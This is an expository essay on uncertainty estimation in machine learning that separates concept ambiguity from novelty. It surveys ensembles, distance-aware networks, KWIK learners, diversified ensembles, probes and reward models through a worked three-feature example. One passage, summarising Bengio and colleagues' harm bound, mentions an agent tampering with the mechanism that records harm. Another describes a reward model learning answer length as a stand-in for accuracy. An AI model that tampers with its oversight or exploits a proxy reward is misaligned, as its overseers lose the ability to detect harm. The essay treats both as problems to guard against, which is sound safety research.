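| 4 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 84.0% |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 84.8% |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%. From the narrowest to the widest networks, the mean score fell by about half on clothing and by three quarters on ordinary digits. Detection of novel images improved slightly because the scores fell even more on the familiar digits. So in this experiment the collapse changed the scale of the uncertainty more than its ranking of images. Fellaji and Pennerath had observed the effect in 2024 without explaining it, and they found that detection became significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

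Kirsch connects the collapse to neural tangent kernel theory, arguing that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from any initialisation. This holds only if the initial output is zero or vanishes with width. With the usual scaling in the kernel regime, the trained networks still differ because their random initial functions differ, so this theory alone doesn't explain the collapse.

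If the disagreement is hidden inside a wide network, it might be recoverable. Kirsch took one network of relative width 64 and trained ten masks, each keeping some rows and columns of the weight matrices and removing the rest. Training rewarded masks that differed from one another and still classified the training digits correctly. The ten sub-models had a mean score of 0.086 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width and 0.192 for ten networks of relative width 4.

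The masks recovered about three quarters of the wide ensemble's disagreement from a single network, but less than half of the narrower ensemble's. Clothing detection was worse than with either ensemble, at 82.7%, and the sub-models were slightly less accurate on digits, at 98.2%.

Kirsch used a simpler method for large pretrained image classifiers. These networks usually average their features over the regions of a picture before classifying it. Kirsch removed this step, so that each region gave its own prediction, and treated the regions as an ensemble. With ResNet classifiers and a seven-by-seven grid of regions, rejecting the images with the highest ensemble uncertainty left a more accurate remainder than rejecting by the original network's uncertainty, but the ensemble was worse calibrated. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and notes that they don't prove that hidden ensembles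 cause the collapse.

Masks could reveal an ambiguous concept if a wide network contains units for both shape and size. One mask could keep the shape units and another the size units. Both sub-models would fit the teacher's labels but give opposite answers for the small red round object. But if training has left only shape units, no mask can recover size. Kirsch's experiments measured novelty detection and overall disagreement, so they don't show how often a trained network retains a second concept.

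### Novel inputs that look familiar

A network that discards information it doesn't need to predict its labels can give novel inputs similar features to familiar ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues called this feature collapse in 2020. If a tank detector has learned only brightness, a bright photograph of a beach produces nearly the same features as a sunny photograph of a tank. A Gaussian process on those features would give the beach a small variance, although nothing like it appears in the training data.

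Feature collapse, which happens in a single network's representation, differs from the collapse of disagreement. Kirsch found that disagreement between random forests also shrinks as they gain trees, although forests learn no such representation.

Some researchers consider feature collapse the main problem an uncertainty estimate must avoid. They want networks to be distance-aware, meaning that uncertainty should grow as an input moves away from the training data. The best-known methods are the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), by Liu and colleagues, and DUE, by van Amersfoort and colleagues. Both put an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network designed to preserve distances between inputs.

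To preserve distances, they use residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and so how quickly g can change. If g changes by at most q times the distance between two inputs, with q less than 1, then the layer's output h(x) = x + g(x) satisfies:

```
(1 - q) |x - x'|   <=   |h(x) - h(x')|   <=   (1 + q) |x - x'|
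```

Two different inputs then can't have the same features. Three such layers with q = 1/2 can shrink a distance to no less than an eighth of its original value. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the lower limits multiply. Ten layers with q = 0.9 could shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion.

There is a good argument for this design. If a feature never varied in training, the labels carry no information about its effect, so a network that discards it assumes it will never matter. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial that uses SNGP as its main example of a single-network method, describes problems where this assumption is dangerous. Engineers who predict how long a machine part will last have few records of parts that ran to failure, and must often predict for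 operating conditions the records don't cover. They already know what they want to predict, and they need a warning when the conditions are new.

Preserving distances also helps with concept ambiguity to some extent. Take a single linear residual layer with q = 1/2, which can multiply each feature by anything from 1/2 to 3/2, and put a linear Gaussian process with unit weights on top. Suppose training stretches the features that the labels support as far as possible and shrinks the others. The noise-free variance at the small red round object is then:

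| Label of the small red square | Features that training stretches | Variance | Concept ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| −1 | shape | 0.9 | 1 bit |
| −1 | shape and size | 4.5 | 1 bit |

The network that prefers shape no longer has a variance of 0, because the layer must keep some information about size. The variance is also higher in both ambiguous cases than in the unambiguous one. This is a better result than either the fixed kernel or the network that drops features entirely gives.

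But the variance in the first row can't fall to 0, even though the labels settle the answer, because a distance-preserving layer has to keep shape and size distinct. The same requirement gives a large variance to any input far from the training data. Suppose a large red round object also has a value of 10 on a fourth feature that was 0 in all the training data. The layer can shrink this value only to 5, so with unit weights the variance is at least 25. A learner choosing its question by variance would ask about this object first, as in the earlier sticker example. That would suit an engineer worried about unfamiliar conditions, but not a learner trying to find out which concept the teacher meant.

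Distance awareness also depends on which distance the layers preserve. SNGP and DUE limit how much distances between features can differ from distances between raw inputs. Two photographs of the same tank, one in sunshine and one under cloud, may differ in nearly every pixel, while adding a small tank at the edge of a picture changes only a few. If a network preserved these distances, the change in weather would count as more novel than the added tank.

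## What should a detector of ambiguous concepts use?

In their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call for a classifier that could automatically notice that data like the tank photographs include no enemy tanks on cloudy days, and ask the user for clarification only when necessary.

The posterior variance v(x) can flag ambiguous cases. For example, it is large at a tank under cloud if the kernel has features for both tanks and weather. But it also leads a learner to ask about harmless novelties and about objects whose labels the data already determine.

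Taylor and colleagues expected Bayesian classifiers to help if they had "the right variables", such as one for how much light levels matter. For the tank photographs, a weight for sunshine and a weight for tanks are enough. In the three-feature example, a teacher sorts objects by colour, shape or size. A linear classifier has a weight for each of these features, but its variance at the small red round object is almost the same whether the teacher's labels fit one concept or two. So the right variables aren't always enough, and the prior also has to treat the concepts as alternatives.

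Gaussian processes come up only once in the discussion of this problem, when Taylor and colleagues credit Gal and Ghahramani with progress on neural networks' overconfidence for showing that dropout (switching off units at random) approximates certain Gaussian processes. To the extent that a network with dropout behaves like a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, its variance doesn't depend on the labels either.

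The agenda also treats the problem as technically the same as robustness to distributional change, where a system might detect that an input is novel and then query a human. The two problems are the same in the tank example but not in the three-feature example.

### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a stricter kind of learner, called KWIK. At each step the environment chooses an input, possibly the worst one for the learner. The learner must either answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct label only when it says "I don't know". A single wrong answer fails the run. A KWIK learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of times it says "I don't know" below a fixed bound.

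The simplest useful version works with a finite list of hypotheses and noise-free labels. The learner crosses off every hypothesis that contradicts a label and answers only when all the remaining ones agree. When they disagree, it says "I don't know" and receives the label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it asks at most N − 1 times. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner never makes a mistake.

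Li and colleagues also describe learners that assume less. One memorises, asking about every input the first time it appears. Another assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the features, and answers only when the new input is itself a weighted sum of inputs it has seen. Suppose each learner has already seen the labels of the large red round object (label 1) and the small red square. The small red round object comes next:

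| Learner | Asks if the square's label is 1 | Asks if the square's label is −1 | Most questions over all eight objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises | yes | yes | 8 |
| Assumes a weighted sum of features | yes | yes | 3 |
| Assumes colour, shape or size | no | yes | 2 |

The memorising learner detects only novelty. The linear learner asks exactly when the noise-free posterior variance under a linear kernel is above zero. Only the learner with a short list of concepts responds to the labels, and it does so because the list is short. There are 256 ways to label eight objects with 1 or −1. If the list contained all of them, 64 would fit each pair of labels, and half of those would give the small red round object the label 1, so the learner would ask in both cases.

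A short list also means the learner needs to ask fewer questions. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has ten regular patrons, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is present unless another is there to keep the peace. A learner that memorises may have to see all 1,024 possible groups of patrons, while one that knows the rule but not which two patrons it involves needs at most 90 questions.

The guarantee can require many labels, however. Suppose the concept is a conjunction, such as "red and round and large", over n possible features. A learner that may guess will make at most n + 1 mistakes, because it can guess "no" whenever it is unsure. A KWIK learner, which may not guess, can need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels, or about a thousand for 20 features and 10^15 for 100. Noise also increases the number of labels needed. Estimating a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with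 95% confidence, takes up to 185 flips by the paper's bound.

Learners can be combined too. Give one learner all multiples of the colour feature, another all multiples of shape and a third all multiples of size. The combined learner asks when any of the three is unsure or when two of them disagree, and it drops each one that turns out to be wrong. This is close to the mixture of one kernel per feature, and it likewise asks about the small red round object only when shape and size both survive. It asks at most 5 times, which is one question for each learner's unknown weight and two more to eliminate the wrong learners. (The printed formula subtracts the second number, but the argument given for it adds the two.)

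All of this assumes that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list. If the teacher's rule is "at least two of the three features are 1", a learner that considers only the hypotheses colour, shape and size fails as the kernel mixture did. After three labels only shape remains, and the learner gives a large red square the wrong label. It never corrects this error, because a KWIK learner sees labels only when it asks for them, and with one hypothesis left it stops asking.

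*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor and colleagues worked, calls this assumption one of the main problems with the approach. It suggests a weaker assumption, that the learner's prior contains a "grain of truth". This means that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f, where Q(f) is the rule's probability under the learner's prior, P(f) is its probability under the correct prior, and k is a constant. The learner may then underestimate a rule's probability by a factor of up to k, but it can't rule out any rule that might be true. The talk reports only initial results under the weaker assumption. Another relaxation, which Taylor and colleagues cite, lets the truth lie outside the list, but learning can then take exponentially many labels even when all the hypotheses are linear.

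### Keeping the inputs and changing the labels

The three-feature example suggests a check that anyone can run on an uncertainty score:

1. Choose training inputs on which the candidate concepts sometimes disagree.
2. Write two sets of labels for these inputs, one that only a single concept fits and one that several fit.
3. Fit the model to each set and compare the scores at a new input where the surviving concepts disagree.

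The score should be higher for the second set of labels. If fitting involves randomness, as with neural networks, you need several runs on each set to tell a real difference from variation between runs.

These are the results at the small red round object for scores from the earlier sections:

| Score | Only colour fits (0 bits) | Shape and size fit (1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance, fixed kernel | 2 | 2 |
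| Ensemble variance, infinitely wide networks | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Random network distillation, expected error | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Student-t process variance | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian process classifier, variance | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| Mutual information between label and function | 0.35 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Variance on distance-preserving features | 0.5 | 0.9 or 4.5 |
| Fitted relevance of each feature | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
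| Mixture of one kernel per feature | 0 | 1 |

The first three fail completely, and the Student-t process moves in the wrong direction. The next two move in the right direction, but too little for any sensible threshold to separate the cases. Only the mixture passes cleanly. Fitted relevance passes if the optimiser weights shape and size equally, and fails if it settles on one of them. Distance-preserving features pass on this object, but a learner using them would still first query an irrelevant feature it had never seen.

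A score can change with the labels without measuring ambiguity, so two further comparisons are useful. The first scores an input that is novel but unambiguous, such as the large red round object with a sticker, under both sets of labels. If its score rises and falls with the ambiguous input's score, the labels are only rescaling the variance. The second swaps the names of the two classes, which shouldn't change the score. Ensembles with random features can fail this test when the classes are coded as 1 and 0.

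The tank photographs can't be used for this check, because no labeling of them could separate tanks from sunshine. The same is true of any benchmark in which two features agree on all the training inputs. A detector that does well on such a benchmark may be detecting ambiguity, or it may be detecting that some combination of features is missing from the training inputs.

### Networks trained to disagree

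Listing the concepts in advance is often impractical, and the usual alternative is to let networks learn them, but ordinary training does this badly. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier whose input has one feature that determines the label and another that merely correlates with it. If the classifier learns the correlated feature, it is confident and wrong on inputs where the two features conflict. A learner that selects its most uncertain inputs for labeling will then skip those cases and select inputs that the classifier already gets right.

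DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, was an early attempt to find the alternative concepts. It trains one network with several output heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, and the heads' predictions must be statistically independent on unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the classifier. DivDis requires independence rather than disagreement because one head could contradict another on every input while using the same feature.

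DivDis then ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the most accurate head. In experiments where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the kind of bird, it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by over 15%.

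Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The second network fits the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. If the networks give the label 1 the probabilities p1 and p2, the penalty is:

```
- log( p1 (1 - p2) + (1 - p1) p2 )
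```

When both networks give the label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network instead gives it a probability of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Both methods use the labels, so changing the labels can change their results. In the three-feature example, suppose the square's label is −1 and the unlabelled set contains all eight objects equally often. A head that learns shape and one that learns size both fit the two labels and are independent of each other, so DivDis would not change them. They disagree on four of the eight objects, including the small red round one, and a label for any one of these four shows which head is right.

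However, a network can also learn rules that no teacher has in mind. If the square's label is 1, colour fits, but so does "shape and size match", which gives 1 to large round and small square objects. These two rules are independent over the eight objects, so DivDis would accept them as two heads. They disagree about the small red round object, so the false alarm returns. If the square's label is −1, the two heads might learn "round" and "colour matches shape" (red and round, or blue and square). These rules also fit and are independent, but both give the small red round object the label 1, so comparing the heads would not reveal the ambiguity there.

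*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) points out that DivDis works best when the concepts are uncorrelated on the unlabelled inputs, and D-BAT when they are anti-correlated. Shape and size are uncorrelated over all eight objects, but anti-correlated if the unlabelled set contains only large squares and small round objects. ACE itself assumes only that the mix rate, the probability that two concepts disagree on an unlabelled input, is at least a minimum that the user sets. The mix rate for shape and size over the eight objects is 1/2.

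Training networks to disagree is also difficult. The number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with a network's parameters, so people optimise a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that two such substitutes are not Bayes consistent, meaning that optimising them perfectly may not maximise the actual disagreement. A detector that relied on one of them could report too little ambiguity.

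It can also be hard to find unlabelled inputs on which the concepts give different labels. Scimeca et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, generate them. At certain stages of training, an image generator can combine features in new ways even if they always occurred together in its training pictures. Ensembles that learned to disagree on these generated images generalised about as well as ensembles in earlier work that collected extra data. In the tank example, such a generator might produce a picture of a tank under cloud, which could be used to ask a person which concept was meant.

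*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) uses no extra inputs. It identifies hard examples during training and encourages the networks to disagree on them. On ImageNet, this improved generalisation, and its uncertainty score beat many existing detectors of novel images. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that restricting training to difficult examples either finds the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or runs into misleading correlations. It also describes random ensembles as a surprisingly strong baseline, though its own method beat them in larger image classifiers.

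Disagreement can also end up measuring novelty instead of ambiguity. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each training image with a probability of 30%, trains several heads to classify the clean images correctly, and rewards them for differing on the blurred ones. This is reasonable for detecting unfamiliar satellite images, but the heads learn to differ on blurred images whether or not more than one concept fits the labels.

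### What each detector needs and how it fails

| Detector | What it needs | When it asks needlessly | When it misses an ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free variance | A kernel | At any unfamiliar input | When the prior plays down a feature that matters |
| Disagreement among listed hypotheses | A list of concepts, with weights | When an implausible concept is on the list | When the true concept isn't on the list |
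| Networks trained to disagree | Unlabelled inputs on which the concepts differ | When the network learns rules that nobody has in mind | When no head learns the true concept |

Because these detectors fail in different ways, a system could combine them. It could use a list of hypotheses to decide which concept to ask about, and a novelty score as a backup in case the true concept is missing from the list. How well this works depends on the kernel.

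In the earlier example, the teacher wants at least two features to be 1, and the three labels have left the learner with only shape. With a linear kernel, three independent inputs determine all the weights, so the variance is zero everywhere, including at the large red square, where the prediction is wrong. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1, the variance at that object is 0.96, so the backup would catch the mistake. But the variance is between 0.96 and 1.00 at all five unlabeled objects, so using the backup would mean asking about all of them.

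A backup of this kind suits cases where asking the teacher takes little effort, or where a wrong answer would do serious harm. It should be a separate alarm, not part of a single uncertainty number, because ambiguity and unfamiliarity call for different questions. If two listed concepts imply different answers, the system should ask which one the teacher meant. If the input is merely unfamiliar, it should ask whether anything about it matters.

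### Bounding the risk of harm

The KWIK learner treats every surviving hypothesis alike, while mutual information gives an unlikely hypothesis almost no influence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between the two. It aims to bound the probability that an action causes harm when several theories of the world fit the data. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all likelier theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

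In the earlier case, "brightness" has 99% of the probability and "tank" has 1%. The system is about to report that a photograph of a tank under a cloudy sky contains no tank, and a wrong report counts as harm. Averaged over the two theories, the probability of harm is 1%, and many systems would go ahead. With α = 0.005, "tank" is a plausible theory and the bound is 100%, so the system should stop and ask. With α = 0.05, "tank" is not a plausible theory and the bound is 0.

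If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step and for every action. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and we accept a 10% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.001. As with KWIK, there is no guarantee if the true theory has a prior probability of zero.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for data drawn independently from one distribution. It requires that no two theories make the same predictions about the observations, so that enough data will single out the true one. Perfectly confounded concepts such as "tank" and "sunshine" violate this requirement. The version with α covers these cases because it doesn't have that requirement.

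One of the paper's examples has the same structure as the tanks. One theory is about whether harm occurs, and the other is about whether some mechanism records it. They agree as long as the recording works, so the data never favour one over the other. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible, and a system could avoid tampering with the mechanism because tampering is harm under one of them.

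To test the idea, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Ten unknown binary weights determine the average reward of each action, which gives 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. The episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected nearly every action, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

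The guarantee makes the system overcautious here too. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 10% tolerance for failure, α must be below about 0.0001, which is at the cautious end of the range. Any one plausible theory is enough to block an action, so a longer list of plausible theories leads the system to block more actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems, along with the difficulty of computing the posterior for realistic theories.

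### Probes for a model's concepts

We could try to detect ambiguity in the internal features that large models already have. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and researchers use probes to find out which concepts the activations encode. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers. One Gaussian process represents the evidence for the label 1 and another represents the evidence against it, and a logistic function turns their difference into a probability.

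Wang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with olives. People disagree about whether an olive is a fruit because the category is vague. But if someone shows you an olive in a martini glass and calls it a "blicket", you may be unsure whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket because you have seen only one example. The probe gave "fruit" a probability of 57% and "blicket" 91%, but its confidence score was 2.3 for "fruit" and only 0.49 for "blicket". This score, which the paper calls episteme, is the negative entropy of the predicted probability, so it is high when the distribution over classifiers is narrow.

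The concept "blicket" is ambiguous, since the word could mean "olive" or "something in a cocktail". But with only one example, almost every input is also novel, so the low score could reflect either ambiguity or novelty.

We can run the label-change check on this probe, with colour, shape and size as the activations and the paper's own settings. A label of 1 acts as a precise observation for one Gaussian process and a vague one for the other, and a label of 0 does the reverse. The variance can therefore depend on the labels, but at the small red round object it is 3.08 whichever label the small red square gets. Episteme there falls from 2.8 when the square's label is 1 to about 0 when it is 0. However, when the square's label is 1, episteme is also about 0 at a large blue round object, although colour is the only one of the three concepts that fits the labels. This is because the probe includes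 a constant term, so "every object is 1" does too.

Wang and colleagues tested the probe on image models. With as few as 10 labelled examples, it identified colour concepts about as well as ordinary probes. When they flipped some labels at random to make a concept vague, its probabilities followed the true level of vagueness much more closely than those of an ensemble of ordinary probes. For novelty detection, they used the variance alone to separate normal pictures from random noise (1,024 of each for a set of synthetic images). It performed about as well as the best classical methods.

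These experiments test vague labels and unfamiliar inputs. In one illustration, changing one label on the same three photographs of rabbits and dogs lowers the probability that a fourth picture is a rabbit to 37%. This shows that the prediction depends on the labels, as any classifier's would. None of the experiments varies how many concepts fit the examples while holding novelty fixed. The method would also work on a language model whose activations are available, but results on images don't show how well.

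### Doubtful scores from a reward model

A reward model scores each answer a language model writes, and developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. One could flag doubtful scores by treating the reward model's last-layer activations as fixed features, putting a Gaussian prior on the final weights, and computing the posterior variance of each score.

Suppose the answer people preferred in every training pair was both more accurate and longer. If the last layer has separate features for accuracy and length, the variance will be high for a comparison between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. This would be a useful warning, because the training pairs never separated the two features. If training has merged the features, or dropped accuracy because length was easier to learn, there will be no warning.

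In other cases, whether a pair of answers is ambiguous depends on people's earlier choices. In the first pair, answer A is more accurate, longer and more polite than answer B, and people choose A. In the second, A is more accurate but shorter and less polite. In the third, A is more accurate and longer but less polite. If people choose A in the second pair, accuracy is the only one of the three features that explains both choices, and it favours A in the third pair, so the third pair is not ambiguous. If they choose B, length and politeness both explain the two choices, but length favours A in the third pair and politeness favours B, so the third pair is ambiguous.

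This is the three-feature example with the differences between answers as the inputs. If each difference is 1 or −1, the weights have unit variance, and a logistic curve gives the probability of each choice, the variance for the third pair is 2.69 or 2.72, as before. Someone who used this variance to flag doubtful scores would send both cases to a human reviewer, or neither.

Checking that such a variance rises on nonsense or off-topic prompts would test only for novelty. To test for concept ambiguity, we could run the label-change check, which keeps the same pairs of answers but reverses some of the choices. If the last layer stays fixed, the refitted variance will barely change. If the whole network is retrained, its features may change, and the result will depend on whether the new features still include the explanation that the network didn't use.
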